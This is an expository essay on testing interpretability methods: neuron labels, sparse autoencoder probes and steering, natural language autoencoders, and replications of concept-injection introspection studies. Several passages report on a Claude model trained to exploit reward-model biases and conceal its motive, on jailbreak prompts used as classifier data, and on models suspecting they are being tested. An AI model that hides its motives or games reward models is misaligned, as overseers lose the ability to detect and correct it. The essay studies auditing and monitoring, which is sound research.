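Goodfire's tests of the labels bear more directly on the dispute. In one, described by DeepTech, an AI agent used the labels of 200 randomly chosen neurons to write new texts that should activate each neuron and similar texts that should not. For the labels that allowed a proper test, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, as did 11% of the texts that were not. The 76% is an estimate of precision on texts written for the test. The test doesn't measure recall, because the agent never looks for activations that the label doesn't cover.

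Tigges and colleagues report three further tests:

- A judge model that read only the label could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- A model used the label to simulate the neuron's activation token by token. For strong activations, putting the simulated values in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.
- An agent used the label to write texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

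The first two tests depend on recall, since a label that omits a common use of the neuron would miss the passages showing that use. But random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron fires only on baseball scores and is labelled "sport", the judge will rarely be wrong, because little random text is about sport. The 11% error rate on similar texts is more informative.

None of these tests requires the neuron to have a single meaning. The label "cat faces or car fronts" could pass them all if it predicted the activations well. Tigges and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They sort each neuron's important activations into modes, based on which other parts of the network the neuron interacts with. They report that most neurons have either a single mode or one that matters far more than the rest, and accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

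*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons contribute to the output. In at most about 1% of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output is the same in both cases, although it looks polysemantic if we consider only the two topics. An automated label based on its activations doesn't mention John.

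Neurons could also be free of superposition even if it exists elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would cause too much noise. The sizes in GPT-2 small make this plausible. Its 36,864 neurons (12 layers of 3,072) all write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so their output directions have to overlap.

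### Objections to the essay

The essay drew wide attention, and some readers treated it as a breakthrough. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports objections from three researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford, who co-wrote the 2023 study of GPT-4's labels with Huang, called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, since by his estimate more than 99.99% of what happens inside leading models is still not understood. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change overall.

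Potts's objection was fairer in October than after the November measurements, although those measurements don't test the account of how neurons grow. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Labelling most neurons would still not show how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

According to Newsroom America, Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The second point is a substantial concession, because a concept carried by a combination of neurons would not appear in any single neuron's label.

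testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work but asked which texts its results came from. The post suggests testing the labels on gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. This is Bolukbasi and colleagues' concern again, and it matters most for safety, where people want labels to hold in situations that nobody has seen before.

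### Telling a misreading from a new story

雷峰网 illustrates recursive generalisation with a neuron that first detects yellow rapeseed flowers, then yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and finally broccoli. Each step is reasonable, but given enough freedom, an ingenious reader could connect almost any two things this way. Cammarata proposed the V shape for a neuron already known to respond to cats and cars, so a critic may suspect that this neuron still responds to unrelated things and has only received a cleverer label.

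The two readings of 4e:55 do make different predictions for some images:

| Image | If the neuron detects V shapes | If it detects cats and cars separately |
|---|---|---|
| Cat face or car front with a sharp V | Active | Active |
| Cat face or car front without one | Silent | Active |
| V shape in something else, such as a flame | Active | Silent |

The first row contains the evidence everyone already had, which doesn't distinguish between the readings. Cammarata's flames and water jets belong in the third row and favour the V shape. Foxes are weaker evidence because they look like cats. The second row is just as important, since a neuron could respond both to V shapes and to cats as such. To be convincing, the test should use new images chosen by someone who knows the label but has not seen what activates the neuron.

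Researchers labelling thousands of neurons could measure how often the labelling agent finds a single main job where there is none. They would mix the top examples of two unrelated neurons and ask the agent whether the examples show one main job. Suppose it answers yes for 90% of real neurons. If it also answers yes for 80% of the mixtures, a yes raises the odds that a neuron has one job by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.9/0.8). If it answers yes for 5% of the mixtures, the factor is 18. Random directions, each a mixture of many neurons, offer another null baseline. Tigges and colleagues include some in their analysis of what neurons compute, but they give the main figures in their abstract without this comparison.

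Recursive generalisation, unlike superposition, also predicts the order in which a neuron acquires its meanings during training. The "iy" neuron should respond to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself", and neurons should rarely acquire a distant meaning without first acquiring the ones in between. Cammarata reports seeing neurons develop this way wherever he has looked. A stricter test would be to write down the expected order from the finished neuron alone, then check it against copies of the model saved earlier in training.

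inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure. Its result will depend on how the study treats labels with an "or" in them.

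## Whether an explanation beats simpler methods at a task

A researcher could label every neuron in a model correctly and still be no better at finding the model's faults than someone who only reads its answers. Critics therefore test usefulness by choosing a task with a measurable outcome, such as telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and checking whether an interpretability method does it better than the best simple alternative. The comparison is fair only if both methods get the same data and a similar amount of tuning.

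Comparison with simpler methods on a task is especially attractive for sparse autoencoders because nobody knows the true features of a language model. Korznikov and colleagues had to generate artificial data to count how many true features an autoencoder recovers. Counting the harmful requests that a classifier misses is much easier.

A false explanation can still be useful, though. A navigator can find a ship's latitude by treating the stars as lights on a sphere that turns around the Earth. A true explanation can also be unnecessary for a task. The best account of the permutation networks seems to be true of about half of them, but a few lines of code can multiply permutations without it. Passing the test therefore supports an explanation only if the method would probably have failed had the explanation been false, and failing counts against an explanation only if a true one should have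 helped.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods at a task. The team and much of the field had invested heavily in autoencoders. They reasoned that if autoencoders will one day help with hard problems, such as detecting that a model is faking good behaviour, "they should enable us to do something new today".

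The task was to tell whether a user wanted something harmful from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, text meant to get round a model's safeguards. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only for, for example, a count of its words. The team trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, which included new jailbreaks and disguises.

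An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. The researchers had expected a probe that reads only a few autoencoder features to do best on those prompts, because it would have less room to pick up accidental patterns. But the best single feature could not even fit the training data, and probes with about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations than on the originals, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

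The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing an unintended difference between the two classes. A feature for question marks separated them suspiciously well, and the team realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed such differences before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe, since it might otherwise have relied on them. The results therefore somewhat understate what autoencoders contributed.

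The team stopped prioritising basic research on autoencoders because of several negative results, including those described below, and known defects such as absorption. They suspected that the field had over-invested in autoencoders, but did not call them useless.

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into meaningful concepts might not produce better probes. How much the failure counts against an autoencoder depends on how likely a perfect one would be to win the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a perfect autoencoder would win 95% of the time and a poor one 10% of the time. A loss then multiplies the odds that the autoencoder is perfect rather than poor by 0.05/0.90, or about 1/18. If a perfect one would win only 20% of the time, the factor is 0.80/0.90, and the loss hardly changes the odds. The DeepMind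 team admitted that, in hindsight, they were much less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should win.

Another commenter suggested that the model might have its own concept of harm, slightly different from the one in the test. A probe trained on people's labels would then be better at finding people's concept, while the autoencoder might have found the model's. Researchers could test this by comparing how well the two methods predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

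### Adding autoencoders to the toolkit

Any single task might be a bad fit for autoencoders, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page. It compares autoencoder probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe.

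Researchers tested whether adding autoencoders helps someone who already has the standard methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, both with and without autoencoder probes among the options. An extra option can lower the final score, because a probe may win on the validation data by luck and then do worse on the test data than the standard method it replaced.

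With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues expected meaningful features to help most when data was poor, so they then cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, or flipped up to half of the labels. Autoencoders did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

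They also did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a feature labelled as responding to living rooms scored 0.99 on English prompts (guessing gives 0.5). It scored 0.64 on French translations because it never activated on the French phrase, and its label did not mention that it was limited to English.

An earlier study at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes that used every token in a prompt instead of only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced an advantage, but it shrank against a better baseline. Last-token autoencoder probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the autoencoder probes used all the tokens and the baselines still used only the last, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% against a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work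 on SAE Probing* says the researchers were repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs" until they found a stronger baseline.

The autoencoders had one narrow success. A feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, and many of the conflicting labels turned out to be wrong. Logistic regression also revealed errors of this kind. But on the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, which had been trained on the faulty labels.

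### Steering a model towards a concept

Probing only requires reading activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested steering, which means changing activations so that a model includes a given concept in its answers. It used 500 concepts from published lists of autoencoder feature labels. For each concept, the methods that needed training got 144 examples written by language models.

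A language model graded every steered answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c). Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single zero makes the whole score zero. These are averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models:

| Method | Detecting the concept (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
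|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

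The detection task was not very demanding, since counting words worked almost as well as reading activations. The autoencoders scored poorly on it largely because of how their features were chosen. When Wu and colleagues chose features using the training examples instead of the published labels, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Steering did not improve, so a feature that detects a concept well may still be a poor way to produce it. The researchers acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas, which may partly explain the low scores.

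In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the labels using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features whose activity matched a tag, kept the 50 best matches from each site, and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. On several sites, steering scores came close to the score of about 0.6 that LoRA had reached in AxBench, but prompting still did better.

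This is a partial rebuttal, as Jørgensen and Hansen call it. The LoRA score was measured on AxBench's concepts, and the new ones may be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The method also selects the features with the clearest matches, whereas AxBench sampled from all the published labels. But steering nearly matched prompting on the grade for including the concept, which suggests that the selected features do influence the topics they are named after. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering as "*controlled* damage" and doubt that it will be useful in products.

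### Looking for concepts that nobody has named

All these tasks start with an already named concept. A researcher who can name a concept can usually collect examples of it and train a probe, which gives simple methods an advantage. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) argues that autoencoders are more valuable when the goal is to discover the concept. For example, an auditor may want to find out what is biasing a model's decisions without already suspecting a particular cause.

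The DeepMind team largely agreed that autoencoders were most promising for discovery. However, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who co-led the work, compared them to clustering algorithms and said it was unclear whether they generate better hypotheses than simpler techniques. For example, the question-mark feature revealed an unsuspected flaw, but Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and reading the passages that activated it most.

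Marks estimated that discovering unexpected problems makes up only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. He thought most of the rest comes from controlling a known concept when no data isolates it. His example was a classifier that relies on gender to guess people's professions from their biographies. A person can remove the autoencoder features about gender without needing examples that break the correlation between gender and profession. But Marks conceded that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than he had thought. Another researcher doubted that data isolating a concept would often be impossible to create, given as much effort as interpretability takes.

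### Explanations written by a language model

Researchers can also test whether a method is useful for discovery by planting something in a model and seeing who finds it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, including Marks, ran such a test at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of features with a written description. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. A verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a text of up to about 500 tokens. A reconstructor reads only that text and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for texts that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

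1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. A value of 0 means that the text helps no more than always guessing the mean, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not reward truth or even readable English. In early experiments, some verbalisers' text became garbled as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This keeps the text readable but also introduces Opus 4.5's guesses about what an activation might contain.

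The test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide the reason. An AI agent then investigated the model and succeeded if it found that the model knew it was exploiting reward-model biases.

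According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with no access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the motive behind them.

The NLA's advantage depended on the setting. When agents could search the early training data that contained the invented documents, a plain search did well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. It had to be trained on the right layer, too. The researchers chose one where earlier work on this model had located a relevant feature, and explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar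 model would not know which layer to choose.

The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights contained knowledge of the fake study. It may have drawn some of what it wrote from those weights instead of reading it from the activation. This matters to anyone claiming that the model was thinking about reward models while writing a recipe, though not to an agent that only wants to find the motive.

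### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain false statements. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another named a particular Korean chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that statements repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. But the rate of false statements stayed roughly level during training although reconstruction improved, so a good reconstruction score does not guarantee that each sentence is true.

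They measured these errors by comparing the explanations with the prompt, which isn't possible for statements about what the model privately believes. NLA explanations suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. To check these rates, the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, and measured suspicion fell or stayed the same on all eleven. This supports using the measure to compare tests, but it doesn't establish 26% as the true rate. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which Claude openly stated its suspicion.

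A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a model might lie, or might work out the answer only when asked. These arguments are reasonable, but the usefulness test requires measuring whether the NLA does better than asking.

### Generating a hypothesis and confirming one

A method that is often wrong can still be a good source of hypotheses if they are easy to check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA explanations mentioned that language long before it appeared in the output, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that in some training examples, someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they found such examples when they searched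 the training data.

The NLA generated that hypothesis, and the search confirmed that the faulty examples existed. Retraining the model without them would better test whether they caused the behaviour. In another case, Claude ignored a rigged calculator's answer of 492 and reported the correct 491. NLA explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the sum in advance, and a separate method, which traces the influence of autoencoder features, supported this.

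An NLA can sometimes also help with confirmation. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. Claude then often rhymed with "mouse" or "house", but the change worked only about half of the time. As with other interventions, success shows that the added direction can affect the rhyme, but it doesn't show that every sentence in the explanation was true.

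The auditing result also supports using NLAs to generate hypotheses more than to confirm them. If runs were independent and each had a 15% chance of success, the chance of finding the motive at least once in ten runs would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. At 3% per run, it would be 26%. Even at the higher rate, eight or nine of the ten reports would be wrong. The grader in the experiment knew the answer, but investigators in a real audit would need other evidence to recognise the right report, such as training data or a successful prediction about new behaviour. The same applies to Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which the research round-up *AI Safety at the Frontier* also describes as surfacing hidden thoughts.

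### The dispute over the programme's worth

In the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (2023), Stephen Casper called for benchmarks of usefulness, which would measure whether a tool helps people predict a model's response to new inputs, control the model through targeted edits, or replace it with a simpler program that does the same job. He complained that researchers instead chose small tasks whose solutions a person could easily write down, although people use neural networks precisely for tasks where nobody can do this. He did not object to exploratory work, as long as researchers presented it as such and it made up a smaller share of interpretability research.

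Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the search for mechanisms will probably fail. They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. A model's weights can take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough to understand must leave out most of the detail, including the rare cases where safety failures often occur. They also cite the field's record, from saliency maps to autoencoders, and conclude that "the returns from interpretability have been roughly nonexistent". They would move resources to other work, including representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons and which Hendrycks helped develop.

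The argument about size is a strong reason to doubt that a whole model can be explained in a page, but a weaker reason to doubt that one behaviour can be explained briefly. A single sentence about mistranslated training examples, for instance, may account for the Russian answers. They also treat saliency maps as a single failed method, although plain gradients and GradCAM passed the randomisation tests. Their own alternative, representation engineering, also has mixed results. In AxBench, one of its techniques, linear artificial tomography, scored slightly higher than autoencoders at detection and slightly lower at steering.

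Potts, who co-wrote AxBench, replied to such sceptics in August 2025. He argues that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He also lists improvements that came from studying networks' internals, such as better language model designs inspired by the discovery of induction heads. But on safety he concedes, "I still don't have a success story to point to here". When GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it through training and instructions, apparently without help from interpretability. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on behavioural tests for now and invest in interpretability for the long term.

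Some of the premises in this dispute are open to experiment, while others are not:

| Premise | Who relies on it | What kind of premise it is |
|---|---|---|
| Current tools rarely beat simpler methods on practical tasks | Casper, Hendrycks and Hiscott | Empirical; the 2025 trials support it for autoencoders |
| A short explanation must miss important rare cases | Hendrycks and Hiscott | Empirical for any one behaviour; researchers can test the explanation on rare inputs |
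| Studying internals has already improved models | Potts | Empirical, but the answer depends on what counts as interpretability |
| Behavioural tests will break down as the stakes rise | Potts | A forecast |
| The money would do more good elsewhere | Hendrycks and Hiscott | A forecast combined with a judgement about priorities |

The Russian answers may be the kind of success that Potts could not find, since they came up while Anthropic was checking a model before release. But they give little support to the search for mechanisms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the verbaliser as a black box, because nobody can tell which part of an activation led it to write a given sentence. The verbaliser is therefore closer to the top-down methods that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend than to the circuits they criticise.

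## Whether a finding repeats on other models: reports of introspection

An NLA relies on a second model to describe the first one's activations. If a model could reliably describe its own activations, the second model would be unnecessary, and asking the first would be an easy way to monitor it. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that some Claude models can occasionally detect changes researchers have made to their activations. Other researchers then tried to repeat the finding on models whose internals they could access, and got conflicting results.

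### What a failure can mean

Reproduction means rerunning a study with its original materials, here the same code, prompts and model. Replication means repeating the study with new code, data or models. Generalisation is how far a finding extends beyond the cases studied. Claude Opus 4.1 could sometimes notice changes to its activations even if no other model does, but it would then be false to say that large language models in general notice such changes.

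A replicator who can't get the original model has to use another one, and a failure then has several possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The original claim is false | The result also fails on the original model |
| The second model lacks the ability | Several teams fail on that model after a wide search of settings |
| The protocol changed in a way that matters | The result appears on the second model under other settings |
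| The replicator made an error | Another team succeeds with the same model and settings |

### The concept-injection experiment

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added known concepts to the activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed. A trial works like this:

1. The researcher records the activations at one layer on a prompt such as "Tell me about oceans", just before the reply begins, and subtracts the average for many other words. The difference, v, is the concept vector for "oceans".
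2. A new prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind. It asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. From just before the question until the end of the reply, the researcher adds the vector to the residual stream at that layer, so that h becomes h + αv. The number α sets the strength. Control trials leave the activations alone.
4. A second language model grades the reply. A success must claim to detect a thought, name the right concept, make the claim before mentioning the concept, and be coherent.

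The rule about order excludes models that only notice the effect on their own writing. One trial doesn't count because Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and only then changed its answer.

Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials. That result is compatible with an underlying false-positive rate of up to about 3%, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

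Lindsey concluded that the models have some "functional introspective awareness", but that it is highly unreliable. To count as introspective under Lindsey's definition, a report must be accurate, causally depend on the state it describes, and not be inferred from the model's own output. The model must also internally represent the state as a state, for example as "a thought about oceans" rather than just an impulse to say "oceans". Lindsey acknowledged having only indirect evidence that the models meet this last condition.

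### Two ways to say yes without noticing

*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes causal bypassing as one way a report can be accurate without being introspective. An intervention changes a model's internal state and also causes a correct report of that state, but the report doesn't depend on the state. For example, a model fine-tuned to take risks may describe itself as a risk-taker because it learned that description in training, not because it has examined how it now makes decisions.

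Naming the injected concept is clearly open to this objection, because adding the vector for "oceans" makes words about oceans more likely whatever the question. Morris and Plunkett at first considered the yes-or-no part safe, since oceans have nothing to do with whether a concept was injected. A commenter objected by imagining a playwright who will win $1,000 for working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. The playwright is writing a scene in which a neuroscientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything. The easiest solution is for the patient to say yes and report seeing an aardvark. A model steered towards oceans might likewise say yes because a yes leads naturally to words about oceans. Morris and Plunkett added a note that the yes-or-no part might not avoid the problem either.

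Lindsey tested the playwright explanation by changing the prompt so that a model could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could then mention oceans without claiming to have detected anything, but its detection rate was still 18% over 50 trials. This counts against the explanation, at least in its simple form.

Another possibility is that injection makes a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, measured the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" in Mistral's 22-billion-parameter model and some smaller ones. Injection raised this difference for the question about injected thoughts, but also for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?"

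Lindsey had also asked control questions whose answer is no, and found that injection did not produce more yes answers. But injection can push a model toward yes without changing its answer. In an invented example, the logit difference (yes minus no) starts at −3 for the detection question and −8 for the control, and injection adds 4 to both. The model now says yes to the detection question, at +1, but still says no to the control, at −4. Godet therefore asked for the logits, while noting that the results on small models have no bearing on larger ones.

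Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, compared the detection question with factual controls across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength in Llama 3.1 8B. In the best combination, detection appeared to be 97.3% accurate. But the injection raised the logit difference by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for the controls, and the two shifts were almost identical in every other combination. The yes-or-no test therefore gave no evidence of introspection in this model.

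### Asking where instead of whether

Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the same Llama model which sentence it was in, so that a general tendency to say yes wouldn't help. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy.

In *Introspection via localization* (2025), Godet found a similar ability in small models. Godet wrote that the result had "updated me quite a bit", and suggested that the models might have trouble admitting that they had detected something, rather than detecting it.

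These results answer the objection about yes answers, but they support a weaker claim than Lindsey's. The Llama model located only injections made in its first few layers, where adding a vector to a sentence is much like changing its words. It could then pick out the injected sentence much as it would an odd sentence in ordinary text.

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the test harder by adding "none" as a possible answer. They injected concepts at one of ten tokens in three open models and read the answer directly from the logits, so no grader was needed. Averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens, the models found the right position 44–66% of the time and correctly answered "none" on 63–89% of unaltered prompts. Random vectors of the same size did not produce these results, so the models were not just reacting to the size of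 the change. But when the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama 3.1 8B answered "none" on only 13% of unaltered prompts. Zou and colleagues also used only the 300 concepts that worked best in a preliminary test, so accuracy for concepts in general is probably lower.

### Detecting something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model claimed to detect a thought in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). With injection, the detection rate at the best layer reached 53.9% in Qwen and 31.7% in Llama. The rate of correctly naming the concept never exceeded 14% in either model, even though the grader accepted loosely related answers such as "cold" for "snow".

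The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Right answers tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before but mentioned the concept much less often, especially after injections in later layers. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, then guess what it is, and that continuing the injection sometimes pushes the guess towards the right word.

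If that is also true of Claude, the detection in Lindsey's 20% may be genuine, but much of the naming is an effect of the injected vector. *Introspection or entropy?* (2026) reports a similar result for 14 open models. When asked whether they detected a thought about oceans, the models were no more likely to say yes when the injected concept was oceans than when it was something unrelated, such as masquerades.

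However, that study left the injection on while the models answered. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) applied the injection only to an earlier part of the conversation and removed it before asking the question, so any detection had to rely on stored traces of the earlier activations. According to Lederman and Mahowald, those traces let Qwen-32B distinguish the injected concept from others on a list. They reply that information can persist in a model without being available to whatever process detects the injection.

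Lederman and Mahowald also checked for a tendency to say yes. On plain factual questions, injection made both models favour "no" more strongly, the opposite of what Godet saw in small models. But they also asked stranger questions with the same framing. At one setting that worked well for detection, 29% of Qwen's coherent replies said that it could feel its hands, and 16% said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were below the detection rate, so they still believe that some detection is genuine. At many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection. In an earlier version of their paper, they treated the layers without this problem as evidence of "direct access" to internal states. They withdrew that interpretation after finding that prompt length could explain the difference.

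### No successes in 400 trials

In 2026 an independent researcher also tried Lindsey's experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, counting a reply as a success only if it met all four of Lindsey's grading conditions. Llama had no successes in 400 injection trials and no false positives in 80 control trials. At low injection strengths it wrote coherently but did not mention the injected concept, and at high strengths it named the concept in the middle of gibberish. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from the way Anthropic trains Claude.

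Chance does not plausibly explain the failed replication. It ran 80 trials at each of five strengths, and a 20% success rate at just one strength would have produced about 16 successes. But there are good reasons to suspect the protocol. The main test injected at layer 84 of 126, copying the relative depth that worked best in Claude, and further tests used layers 70, 90 and 100. None used the early layers, where Lederman and Mahowald had the most success with the same model. They had found a detection rate of 31.7% at layer 30 but only 4.3% at layer 70.

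The 400 trials also used only two concepts, "love" and text in capitals. If a model fails to detect half of all concepts, it will miss both of two randomly chosen concepts a quarter of the time, and running more trials with the same two won't change that. The researcher also used a compressed version of the model and different injection software. However, Lederman and Mahowald's rates include only coherent replies and don't require the model to name the concept, so they don't show that Llama can meet Lindsey's full criterion. The failure does show that settings suited to Claude may not work on another model.

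### Inside the detection mechanism

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of open models that produce reports of introspection, working mainly with Gemma 3 27B and 500 concepts. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check.

The ability to detect injected thoughts depended on training. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it reported detecting a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. In OLMo, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, the ability appeared when training began to contrast preferred answers with rejected ones. Gemma's tendency to refuse also hid some of the ability. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, detection at one strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model that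 fails Lindsey's test may therefore be able to detect injections but not report them.

Macar and colleagues tested one version of the bias objection, in which a model outputs "yes" whenever the injected vector points far enough along a single "yes" direction, d. For two concept vectors a and b, the differences a − b and b − a have opposite components along d, so at most one could trigger detection. But both differences triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, which a single direction can't explain.

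They then traced a two-stage mechanism. Features they call gates normally promote the answer "No". Injection activates many earlier features, each sensitive to certain kinds of change, and these suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the gates' normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed state into a run without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time.

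This is good evidence against a fixed "yes" direction, but it only partly answers Godet's objection. Many of the gates are also active around negative answers to ordinary questions. An injection that suppresses a general mechanism for saying no could also push the answer to "Does 1+1=3?" towards yes. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare the same gates on detection and control questions under the same injections.

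Zou and colleagues objected that Macar and colleagues had found the gates using transcoders, which are trained approximations of a model's layers, and had relied on a language model to grade the replies. Zou and colleagues worked directly with attention heads and also found two stages. Changing the outputs of 32 heads affected whether a model reported a position, and one or two later heads affected which position it reported. The findings agree only partly, because Macar and colleagues had found that ablating whole layers of attention heads barely affected detection. The models and tasks differed, so both could be right, but the details of the mechanism have not been replicated.

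### Anomaly detection or introspection

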